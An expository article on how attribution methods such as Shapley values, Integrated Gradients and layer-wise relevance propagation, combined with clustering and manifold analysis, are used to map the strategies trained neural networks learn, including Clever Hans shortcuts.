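# Mapping the strategies neural networks learn with attribution and manifold methods

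## What a learned strategy is, and how attributions can show it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes an input, written as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns an output $f(x)$, such as a score for the class "ship" or the probability that a patient has a disease. A feature is any part of the input that we can score separately, such as a pixel of a photograph, a column in a table of patient records, or a base in a stretch of DNA. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs agree with the right answers on a set of examples. Nobody specifies which features the network should use, and the trained weights, often millions of them, do not provide a readable list of the features it does use.

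Attribution methods try to reconstruct such a list after training, one input at a time. An attribution is a score for how much one feature contributed to one output. Researchers can compute these scores for thousands of inputs and use them to group inputs for which the network used similar features. They interpret each group as a strategy the network has learned.

### Why test accuracy leaves the question open

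Researchers usually judge a trained network by its accuracy on a test set, a set of examples not used in training. Accuracy measures how often the network is right, but two networks can reach the same right answers from different features. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in random details of training, such as the starting weights, and compared those whose accuracy was within three percentage points of the best in the pool. The features with the highest attributions differed between networks, even on inputs they classified the same way.

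A test set also tends to share the accidental patterns of the training set, because both usually come from the same collection. Suppose that X-rays from one hospital carry a distinctive marker, and that this hospital sees more pneumonia. The marker then predicts pneumonia in both the training and test images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that accuracy stays high in such cases through model selection and final testing. It can drop sharply once the network is used on data in which the marker is missing or is related to pneumonia differently.

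In a recent example, Jouaiti and Ma (2026, *All I Hear is Noise*) studied five collections of speech recordings that researchers use to build detectors for conditions such as depression and Parkinson's disease. They trained one classifier on the full recordings and another on only the stretches without speech. On TORGO, a collection of speakers with and without the speech disorder dysarthria, one set of acoustic measurements gave an F1 score of 0.82 for the full recordings and 0.90 for the silence. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.) TORGO has only 15 speakers, about three of them in the test set, so that gap means little, and in one of the Parkinson's collections silence gave clearly worse results than speech. The evidence is firmer for UCLASS, a collection of recordings from 128 people who stutter, where a classifier could tell from silence alone where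 a recording took place, with an F1 of up to 0.89. The room or the microphone evidently leaves a trace in the recording. The score of a classifier trained on whole recordings cannot show whether it uses that trace or the speech.

### From one list of weights to many

Attributions have a canonical definition for linear models (*Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, 2025). A linear model computes $f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, with the same weights for every input. Given a baseline $\tilde{x}$, a set of values that stand in for "feature absent", feature $i$ contributes $w_i(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$, and the contributions add up exactly to $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$.

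A nonlinear model can rely on different features for different inputs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, show this by comparing two classifiers of iris flowers. The linear classifier separates one species from two others by sepal width for every flower, while the nonlinear classifier uses sepal width and sepal length in proportions that change from flower to flower. The same thing happens on a larger scale in a deep network that recognises ships, where the main evidence is the wheelhouse in some photographs and the sails or the bow in others.

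A single list of important features is still inadequate when it is averaged over many images. When Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged the attributions over many ship photographs, the centre of the image came out as the most important region. This is true but nearly useless, because it reflects where photographers put ships. The sails and the wheelhouse no longer show up in the average. Telling them apart requires keeping the individual attributions and looking for groups among them.

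### Attribution vectors and strategies

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes attribution as the narrow problem of splitting a single prediction into contributions from each feature. The list of these contributions for one input is called an attribution vector. For an image with $d$ pixels, the vector has $d$ entries and can be displayed as a heatmap, where brighter spots mark higher scores. Methods split the prediction in different ways. Shapley values average a feature's effect over all orders in which features can be added, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the layers to the input. With any method, each input becomes a point in a space with one axis per feature, called attribution space or, in some papers, explanation space.

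A strategy is a recurring way of using features to reach an output, and researchers infer it from inputs with similar attribution vectors. Because a strategy recurs, a heatmap that highlights a sail in one photograph is weaker evidence of one than similar heatmaps for two hundred photographs. The term "strategy" does not imply planning or intention, and a network can have several strategies for the same class.

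The definition covers which features a network used but not how it computed its output from them. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that an ideal explanation would extract the whole causal chain from input to output, and that scores for each feature are a reduced form of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, adds that a heatmap can identify an influential region without showing how the network represents those pixels from layer to layer.

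A list of the inputs that mattered can leave out how a network combines them. Addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, is an example. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that perform it in two ways. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. The Clock algorithm then multiplies coordinates, which in effect adds the two angles. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and works out the answer from the slice in which that point falls. Both algorithms depend on the same inputs, the two numbers being added, so a list of inputs would not distinguish them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes how deep the difference goes, and argues that both kinds of network carry out one abstract procedure with different low-level parts. This dispute is about computation, and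 it could arise only because researchers had inspected the neurons.

An attribution also isn't necessarily a causal effect. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, most methods measure associations relative to a reference set of inputs, and these associations are causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state. The safest way to find out how changing a feature would affect the output is to change the feature and observe the output.

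### The horse that could not count

Psychologists learned that lesson from Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited the horse in the early 1900s, and a commission found no trickery in 1904. Pfungst's book *Clever Hans* reports tests that varied what the questioner and the horse could see. When Pfungst showed the horse a number card, it answered correctly 98% of the time if the questioner could see the card and 8% of the time if nobody present could. For sums, the counts were 29 of 31 and 3 of 31. In tests with large blinders, the horse answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which it could see the questioner and 6% of those in which it could not. It was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number.

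More correct answers under ordinary conditions would not have exposed this, because the cue and the answer always came together. Pfungst got his result by separating them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws the parallel with machine learning, where the best-known case is an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the photograph.

A Clever Hans strategy relies on a cue that goes with the right answer in the data but has no connection to it outside the data. Inspecting the network can't settle whether that outside connection exists, because it is a fact about the world. Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that, within a dataset where the tag appears on horse pictures, treating the tag as a sign of a horse is perfectly valid. Attributions can show that a network uses the tag, but it takes someone who knows about photographs to recognize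 this as a mistake.

### The procedure in four steps

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a routine procedure for finding strategies, which they named spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). Later versions use other attribution and grouping methods but follow the same basic steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | A trained network and *n* inputs | *n* attribution vectors, one score per feature |
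| Compare | The *n* attribution vectors | A measure of similarity for pairs of inputs |
| Embed or cluster | The similarities | A few coordinates for each input, a group label, or both |
| Inspect and test | The groups and the original inputs | A description of each strategy, with evidence for or against it |

Delzer and Bender give a small example with handwritten digits. They coloured half of the zeros red and left every other digit white. A network trained on these images can recognise a red zero by its colour, but it has to use shape to recognise a white one. The first step produces a heatmap for each zero. The second measures the similarity between heatmaps, from close to 1 for near-identical ones towards 0 for very different ones. The third step sorts the zeros into two distinct clusters. The clusters are unlabelled, so a person has to look at the members of each to interpret it. In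 this example, one cluster clearly corresponds to colour and the other to shape.

This is still an interpretation, because the red and white zeros are different images whatever the network does with them, and that difference can affect the heatmaps. The second half of the last step is meant to check for this. One could recolour a red zero white and see whether the network still calls it a zero, which is like putting blinders on the horse. The example is also an easy one, with a simple cue and two groups of equal size. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy works less well when the features are complex or one group is very small, which is a problem because an auditor may be looking for a rare group.

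### Few coordinates instead of many

The third step depends on dimensionality reduction, which replaces each long vector with a short one while trying to keep the arrangement of the points. Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026) observe in *FADEx* that these methods stretch some neighbourhoods and shrink others, so the density and closeness of clusters in the picture can mislead.

A few coordinates can be enough to describe data with many dimensions. In *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data*, Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2022) used photographs of a car taken from camera positions 5 degrees apart around it. Each photograph has 384 by 288 pixels, so it is a point in a space of 110,592 dimensions, but a single number, the camera angle, accounts for the differences between the photographs. The researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the straight directions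 along which a set of points varies most, and plotted the first three coordinates. The points formed a bent, irregular loop and were roughly evenly spaced along it.

The loop is a manifold, a possibly curved set that looks flat close up and needs only a few coordinates to describe a position on it. Its intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed, is one. Because the loop twists, it takes many more straight directions to contain it, and the first 20 together captured only 91.5% of the variation. A set of points with a very low intrinsic dimension can therefore still look fairly high-dimensional when described with straight directions.

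Real data are rarely as simple as the example of a car on a turntable. *Manifold learning* (2023) states the usual assumption that data points lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold inside the larger space. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) cautions that people in machine learning use the term "manifold" less rigorously than mathematicians do.

### Three things called a manifold

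Research on trained networks uses the word "manifold" for three different sets of points. Using the word without full rigour does little harm here, but failing to specify which set is meant does more.

The data manifold is the region of input space near which realistic inputs lie. Photographs of faces, for example, occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, whereas an image with random pixel brightnesses is noise. Each point in this space is an input, positioned by its feature values, and the manifold does not depend on any network.

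The set of attribution vectors of one network also has a point for each input, but a point's position depends on how the network uses the features. Two patients with very different records can have points close together if the network based both predictions mainly on blood pressure. The same patients may have different positions if another network is trained. A claim that strategies lie near a low-dimensional manifold is about this set of attribution vectors.

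In prediction space, each point is a whole network, placed by its predictions on a fixed set of inputs. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained 2,296 configurations of network and training method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They saved each one about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 networks. With 50,000 images and ten classes, the prediction space has 450,000 dimensions. Three coordinates explained 76% of the "stress", a measure of how well the lower-dimensional map preserves the distances between networks, and 50 explained 98%.

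This regularity does not show that all these networks learned the same strategies. The construction does not use attributions, and two networks that give identical predictions on the chosen images occupy the same point in prediction space even if one relies on the sails and the other on the water.

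## How Shapley values and related methods turn a decision into a vector

The attribution vector is easy to compute for a linear model, because each feature's contribution is independent of the other features. In a nonlinear network, the contribution depends on what else is in the input. A copyright tag might raise the score for "horse" a lot in a photograph of an empty field but hardly at all in a photograph of a horse. An attribution method has to use one of these contributions or average them.

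### Sharing out the output

Lloyd Shapley solved a version of this problem in 1953 for games in which players earn something together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates his solution with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, and party C has 2. Passing a vote takes a simple majority, which any two parties have together but none has alone. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always gives it a majority. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and party C has as much voting power as A or B.

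For a network, the features take the place of the parties. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the output when the features in a subset $S$ keep their actual values and baseline values replace the rest. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The square bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The sum is therefore the average effect of adding feature $i$ over all orderings.

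Four axioms uniquely determine this formula. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the output minus the baseline output, $\sum_i\phi_i=v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. Symmetry gives equal scores to two features that make the same difference to every subset containing neither of them. Nullity gives a score of zero to a feature that never makes any difference. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. Nullity doesn't follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues say it does. Dividing the total equally among all features, used or unused, satisfies those three and violates nullity.

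In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought the idea into wide use under the name SHAP. They considered every method that explains an output as a constant plus one score for each feature present, and showed that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, absent features must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same in every context. The scores are unique only once $v$ is fixed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that different background data for the absent features define different Shapley values.

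### From every subset to a few thousand

The Shapley formula uses all $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features. With 16 features, that means 65,536 evaluations of the network. Beechey and colleagues computed exact values for a Minesweeper board of 16 squares and called this size the feasible limit. With 30 features, there are about a billion subsets, which would take twelve days to evaluate at a millisecond each. Exact computation is infeasible for a colour photograph with a thousand pixels, so researchers often score patches instead of pixels.

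Some models, including linear models and decision trees, have enough structure to avoid the enumeration, but neural networks generally do not. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) notes that exact computation is #P-hard, a class of counting problems regarded as even harder than NP-hard ones. The paper's method proves upper and lower bounds instead of checking subsets one by one. It groups the subsets by which features they include or exclude, bounds the effect of feature $i$ over a whole group at once, and splits a group further when its bounds are too loose. For a linear model, the first bounds are already exact. For a network, the number of groups can still grow exponentially, although the method handled search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods could. Its main use may be to provide correct answers for checking faster estimates.

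The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is permutation sampling, which draws a random order of the features, starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records each change in the output. A single order takes $d+1$ evaluations and gives one measurement for every feature. The changes in any one order add up to the output minus the baseline output, so efficiency holds even with a single order. Averaging over more orders improves the division among features, but the typical error halves only when the number of orders quadruples.

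KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets more out of each evaluation by turning the problem into a regression. It looks for the scores that come closest to reproducing the output on every subset by simple addition:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<d}w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad w(k)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)},$$

with the scores constrained to add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. With these weights, and no others of the kind that earlier regression methods had chosen by rule of thumb, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. For four features, a subset of one or three features has weight 1/4 and a subset of two has weight 1/8. Very small and very large subsets count most because they come closest to showing what one feature does alone, or what the input loses without it. In practice KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of subsets.

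Most current estimators also evaluate each sampled subset together with its complement. Researchers had known for some time that this pairing reduced the error, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proved why. Any $v$ splits into an odd part, $\tfrac12[v(S)-v(N\setminus S)]$, and an even part, $\tfrac12[v(S)+v(N\setminus S)]$. Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and pairing removes the even part from the regression. The paper's estimator, OddSHAP, fits only the odd part. With 5,864 evaluations per input on a health survey with 79 features, its mean squared error was 0.000058, compared with 0.00062 for an improved version of KernelSHAP and 0.0035 for permutation sampling. On an image network with 16 patches, however, an estimator based on decision trees did slightly better.

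The newest estimators also use earlier results to choose which subsets to evaluate next. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model to the outputs seen so far and evaluates the pair of subsets expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. Choosing the pair takes extra computing time, but in the paper's measurements this is worthwhile once a single evaluation takes about a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough.

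All of these estimators start afresh with every input, which takes a lot of computation for a map of ten thousand inputs. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a second network to output the scores directly. Each training step draws a random input and a random subset of features and uses KernelSHAP's squared error as the loss, so training requires no known Shapley values. FastSHAP then divides any shortfall in the sum of the scores equally among the features. Jethani and colleagues proved that this correction can only bring the estimates closer to the true values. Once trained, the second network explains an input in a single pass. KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations per input to match its accuracy on three tables of census, news and bankruptcy data.

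When mapping strategies, the kind of error matters as well as its size. Errors from random sampling are independent between inputs, so they blur the groups. A learned estimator could make the same error on all similar inputs and group them together, and that group would look like a strategy of the original network. Running a slower estimator on a few members of each group would catch this.

### One rule with three vectors, and one vector for two rules

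Even exact Shapley values can be the same for classifiers that combine features differently. Let $t=1$ if a photograph has a copyright tag and $s=1$ if it has the shape of a horse, with 0 as the baseline for both. One classifier outputs 1 if at least one feature is present, and another outputs 1 only if both are. For a photograph with both features, each feature gets a Shapley value of $1/2$ under either classifier.

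| Rule | Input $(t,s)$ | Output | Shapley values $(\phi_t,\phi_s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ OR $s$ | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| $t$ OR $s$ | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| $t$ OR $s$ | (1, 1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $t$ AND $s$ | (1, 1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

In the third row, adding the tag first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second changes nothing, so its average contribution is 0.5. Under AND, adding the tag first changes nothing and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 1, so its average contribution is also 0.5.

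The OR classifier follows one fixed rule, but its attribution vectors fall on three points. Clustering them would give a tag strategy, a shape strategy and a mixed one. These clusters fairly describe which features were used, but they don't imply that the network contains three separate mechanisms.

The shared point is a more practical problem, because an auditor looking for a Clever Hans strategy can't tell from the vector (0.5, 0.5) which rule a classifier uses. If someone crops the tag out of a photograph that shows both the horse and the tag, the OR classifier still outputs "horse", but the AND classifier no longer does. The result of Fumagalli and colleagues explains why the two rules get the same vector. In both rules the odd part is 0.5 for the full set, −0.5 for the empty set and 0 for each feature alone. The rules differ only in the even part, which Shapley values ignore.

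The missing information is in the interaction term,

$$I=f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0),$$

which compares the effect of both features together with the sum of their separate effects. For OR it is $1-1-1+0=-1$, which means that the features are redundant. For AND it is $1-0-0+0=+1$, which means that each needs the other. A linear rule gives 0.

Nullity guarantees that unused features score zero, but features that affect the output can also score zero. This happens under a third rule, exclusive-or, where the output is 1 if exactly one of the two features is present. For the input (1,1) the output is 0, and each feature raises the output by 1 when added first and lowers it by 1 when added second. Both Shapley values are therefore 0, although removing either feature would change the output. The interaction term is −2.

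### Searching for interactions

Two features have only one interaction to compute, but a thousand features have 499,500 pairs and 166 million triples, and each needs several evaluations of the model. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) makes the search feasible by assuming that only a few interactions matter much. In one of its examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, so their scores don't show that the positive meaning comes from the two words together.

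SPEX describes the output on masked inputs, in which a mask token hides some of the words, as a sum with one term for every subset of features:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T).$$

The Fourier coefficient $F(T)$ measures how much the features in $T$ matter as a combination. In the two-feature example, $F(\{t,s\})$ is a quarter of the interaction term, so it is −1/4 for OR and +1/4 for AND.

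SPEX searches for the large coefficients with masks that group all the coefficients into a limited number of bins. The outputs reveal only the total in each bin, but if few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one large coefficient. To identify it, SPEX changes all the masks by a fixed pattern and measures again. The bin's total keeps or flips its sign depending on which features the large coefficient involves, so each new pattern gives roughly one bit of information about which coefficient it is. The small coefficients in the bin act as noise, so SPEX takes the patterns from an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages sent over noisy channels. For 100 features and interactions among up to five of them, the procedure takes around 20,000 evaluations, while a direct search would have to consider about 79 million combinations.

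Twenty thousand evaluations per input is still a lot for a large network. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number about tenfold by adding a second assumption, that when a group of features has a large interaction, some smaller groups within it do too. For example, if a combination of three words matters, pairs of those words probably matter too. ProxySPEX masks words at random, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the network's output from the mask, and extracts the coefficients from the trees. Around 200 coefficients were enough to predict the outputs about as well as the full set. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted outputs on new masks roughly 15 to 25% better than single-feature scores did.

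The evidence for this hierarchy comes from 20 inputs in each of two tasks. In both, more than 80% of the immediate parts of large interactions were themselves large. But Butler and colleagues measured this on approximations of the networks from SPEX, which assumes few interactions. The method could miss an interaction such as exclusive-or, whose pair coefficient is large while both single-feature coefficients are zero. A decision tree that picks one feature at a time gains nothing from a first split on either feature.

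There is also some doubt about how many features an interaction usually involves. Kang and colleagues found that strong interactions mostly involve fewer than five. Fumagalli and colleagues tested an estimator that treats all interactions of five or more features as zero. It worked well on most models built from decision trees but badly on two neural networks, one for images and one for text, where they confirmed that interactions of five or more features were strong. Their texts had only 14 tokens, so the findings may not conflict, but ignoring these interactions looks safer for tree models than for neural networks.

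An interaction is most convincing when it predicts what a change to the input will do. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026), Butler, Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem, a moral dilemma, so that one answer was clearly right. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini chose that answer only 8% of the time. Shapley values pointed to the separate occurrences of the word "trolley", but replacing the word with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX pointed to a combination of four words, both occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four with synonyms, the failure rate dropped to almost zero. This is a single case, and replacing four words changes a text more than replacing one, so the evidence would be stronger with a test that replaced four other words.

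### Following gradients and passing relevance back

Shapley values can be computed from the network's outputs alone. Other methods save time by using the network's internals, and the two most important for mapping strategies are Integrated Gradients and LRP.

The gradient of $f$ lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes. It is cheap to compute but describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. If the network is already certain, the output may be flat there, and every gradient is close to zero. Integrated Gradients avoids this by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline $\tilde{x}$ to the input:

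$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-\tilde{x}_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\tilde{x}+\alpha(x-\tilde{x})\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, one computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the straight line from $\tilde{x}$ to $x$, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average for each feature by the change in that feature along the line. The scores again add up to $f(x)-f(\tilde{x})$, apart from a small error from using a finite number of points.

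Integrated Gradients needs a function that is defined between 0 and 1. If we write OR as $t+s-ts$ and AND as $ts$, then at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to (1,1) the gradient for the tag is $1-\alpha$ for OR and $\alpha$ for AND. Both average 0.5, so Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) for both rules and, like Shapley values, can't tell them apart. The two methods differ on $ts^2$, which agrees with AND wherever the features are 0 or 1 and so has the same Shapley values. Integrated Gradients gives it $(1/3, 2/3)$, because the output is more sensitive to $s$ along the path. Its scores therefore depend on how the network behaves when the tag and horse are only partly present, and such inputs may never have appeared in training.

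LRP does not use intermediate inputs. It starts from the output score, calls this the relevance of the output neuron, and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. Let $a_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$, let $w_{jk}$ be the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the next layer, and let $b_k$ be the bias, a constant that neuron $k$ adds to its inputs. The basic rule is

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k}R_k,\qquad z_k=\sum_j a_jw_{jk}+b_k.$$

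Each neuron $k$ passes its relevance to the neurons below in proportion to what they contributed to it, and each neuron $j$ adds up what it receives. The last step gives a score to every input feature. A common variant, LRP-$\epsilon$, adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the scores from becoming very large when $z_k$ is close to zero.

A small network shows how much the details matter. Suppose one hidden neuron computes $h_1=\max(0,\,t+s)$ and another computes $h_2=\max(0,\,t+s-1)$. Then $h_2$ alone is the AND rule, and $h_1-h_2$ is the OR rule. For the input (1,1) under AND, $h_2$ receives 1 from the tag, 1 from the shape and −1 from its bias, so LRP gives each feature a score of 1 and the bias a score of −1. For the same input under OR, $h_1$ passes 1 back to each feature and $h_2$ passes back −1 to each, so both features score 0 and the bias gets all the relevance.

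This version of LRP separates the two rules, but it gives neither feature of the OR classifier any credit for an output of 1, because removing either one alone would not change the output. Some implementations leave the bias out of the denominator so that no relevance is lost, but both rules then get (0.5, 0.5) again.

The main practical differences are these:

| | Shapley values | Integrated Gradients | LRP |
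|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Outputs only | Gradients | Weights and activations |
| Cost per input | $2^d$ evaluations if exact, often hundreds or thousands if sampled | Typically tens to hundreds of gradients | One forward and one backward pass |
| Sign | Positive or negative | Positive or negative | Either, though some rules allow only positive scores |
| Total | Output minus baseline output | Output minus baseline output | The output itself, less whatever the biases absorb |

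All three methods give scores in the units of the output. If the output is a probability, a score of 0.2 means 20 percentage points. A raw gradient has different units, such as probability per year of age, and is comparable only after it is multiplied by a change in the feature. LRP's scores have a different total from those of the other two methods because LRP does not subtract a baseline output. Lundberg and Lee interpret LRP as using zero to mean "absent" at every neuron.

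Attribution rules that pass back only positive contributions give tidy heatmaps, but they cannot give a negative score to a feature that counted against the class. Two groups of inputs that differ only in the evidence against the class could then merge on the map.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are the same for any two networks that compute the same function, but LRP scores can differ between such networks because they depend on the hidden neurons. That might be an advantage for someone who wants to know how a network computes its output, but a choice of architecture can then move points on the map. In general, the methods agree less than one would hope. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

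### Which output to explain

Every formula above starts from a single number, and a network usually produces several. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and then converts it into a probability. Suppose a tag and a shape each add 3 to a raw score that starts at 0. The raw score is additive, so the interaction term is zero. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50 with neither feature, 0.95 with one and just under 1 with both. Measured on probabilities, the interaction term is about −0.41, and the same network looks much like an OR rule.

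An agent is a system that chooses actions one after another to collect rewards. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things one might want to explain about an agent: the action it takes, the return it achieves (the total reward from then on), and the return someone would predict for it. They argue that earlier researchers often left unclear which of these they were explaining.

In one example, a vehicle follows road signs to a destination. The sign at the first junction points right and reads 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and reads 2 miles. The vehicle follows both signs and arrives. Each turn costs 1 point and arrival earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would also have led to the destination, by an equally long route. The table shows how each quantity depends on which parts of the first sign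 are known.

| What is explained at the first junction | Both known | Arrow only | Distance only | Neither | Scores (arrow, distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Return achieved | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | (0, 0) |
| Return predicted | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | (−0.25, −0.25) |

All three vectors are correct, because each explains a different quantity. The sign makes the vehicle turn right, so both features get positive scores for the action. The sign doesn't affect the return, because either turn would have worked equally well. It lowers the predicted return, because it reveals that the vehicle is at the first junction and not the second.

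Either feature alone determines the action, so the first row has the same equal split as the OR rule, with values half as large. The equal split also depends on how Beechey and colleagues fill in the hidden feature. For an agent that turns at random whenever it cannot see the arrow, they get (0.5, 0) instead.

The achieved return is the hardest of the three to compute. It requires finding, for each state and each subset of features, the return the agent would get if it saw only those features whenever it visited that state. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) treat each combination of state and subset as a separate learning problem. They train one network to cover all the combinations, with the state and subset as additional inputs, and then estimate the Shapley values as FastSHAP does.

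In games, too, the choice of which quantity to explain can determine whether the vectors differ between positions. Beechey and colleagues studied an agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent has to block. Those two marks get the highest scores for the achieved return, because an agent that couldn't see them might not block and would then lose. Every square scores zero for the predicted return, because the agent predicts a draw whatever is on the board. A map built from predicted returns would therefore put all of this agent's positions at the same point.

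## What stands in for a removed feature, and the manifold of realistic inputs

Shapley values depend on the network's output when some features are absent, but a network accepts only complete inputs, so the absent features need substitute values. A fixed baseline of 0 works for a feature such as a copyright tag, where 0 means there is no tag, but it doesn't work for blood pressure, because no number represents its absence. Researchers therefore often substitute values from real data and average the outputs.

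There are two main ways to do this. Let $x$ be the input to explain, $X$ a random input from the data, $S$ the set of features that are present and $\bar S$ the set of absent ones. Independent removal and conditional removal define the output for $S$ as

$$v_{\text{ind}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Independent removal replaces the absent features with values from any data point, while conditional removal uses only data points that match the present features. If weight is removed from a two-year-old's record, independent removal fills in the weights of patients of all ages, and conditional removal fills in the weights of other two-year-olds. Papers also call independent removal marginal, interventional or off-manifold, and conditional removal observational or on-manifold. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*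 notes that the two methods agree only when the features are independent of each other.

### Two identical features

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example of the difference. Two features are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The function is $f=x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. For the input (1,1), the outputs are:

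| Features present | Independent removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | **(0.5, 0)** | **(0.25, 0.25)** |

Only the third row differs. Independent removal fills in $x_1$ with a coin toss, but under conditional removal $x_2=1$ implies $x_1=1$. Independent removal therefore gives all the credit to $x_1$, while conditional removal splits it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

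The choice can also change how many groups appear on a map. Suppose a third feature, a coin toss, determines which copy the network uses, $x_1$ after heads and $x_2$ after tails. For inputs with $x_1=x_2=1$, independent removal gives the three features scores of (0.375, 0.125, 0) after heads and (0.125, 0.375, 0) after tails. Conditional removal gives (0.25, 0.25, 0) in both cases. A map would therefore show two strategies under independent removal and one under conditional removal. The function switches between features, but the switch never affects the output on real inputs.

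In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight definitions of absence on real data, using the same kind of estimator for each so that differences in computation would not affect the results. The definitions fell into families that ranked features similarly, and a baseline of zero gave different results from the definitions that drew values from the data. The researchers also showed the explanations to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, and collected 3,735 case reviews. No definition made the reviewers more accurate than they were without explanations, so usefulness to reviewers doesn't show which definition is right. The explanations did make the reviewers more confident.

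### Faithful to the function or to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend independent removal on causal grounds. A network's inputs cause its output in a technical sense, whatever causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, we should therefore set it to a value and leave the others alone. Conditioning also treats the observation $x_2=1$ as evidence about $x_1$, so $x_2$ can get credit even if the function ignores it. The nullity axiom doesn't prevent this because it applies only to features that never change $v$, and $v_{\text{cond}}$ does change when $x_2$ becomes known.

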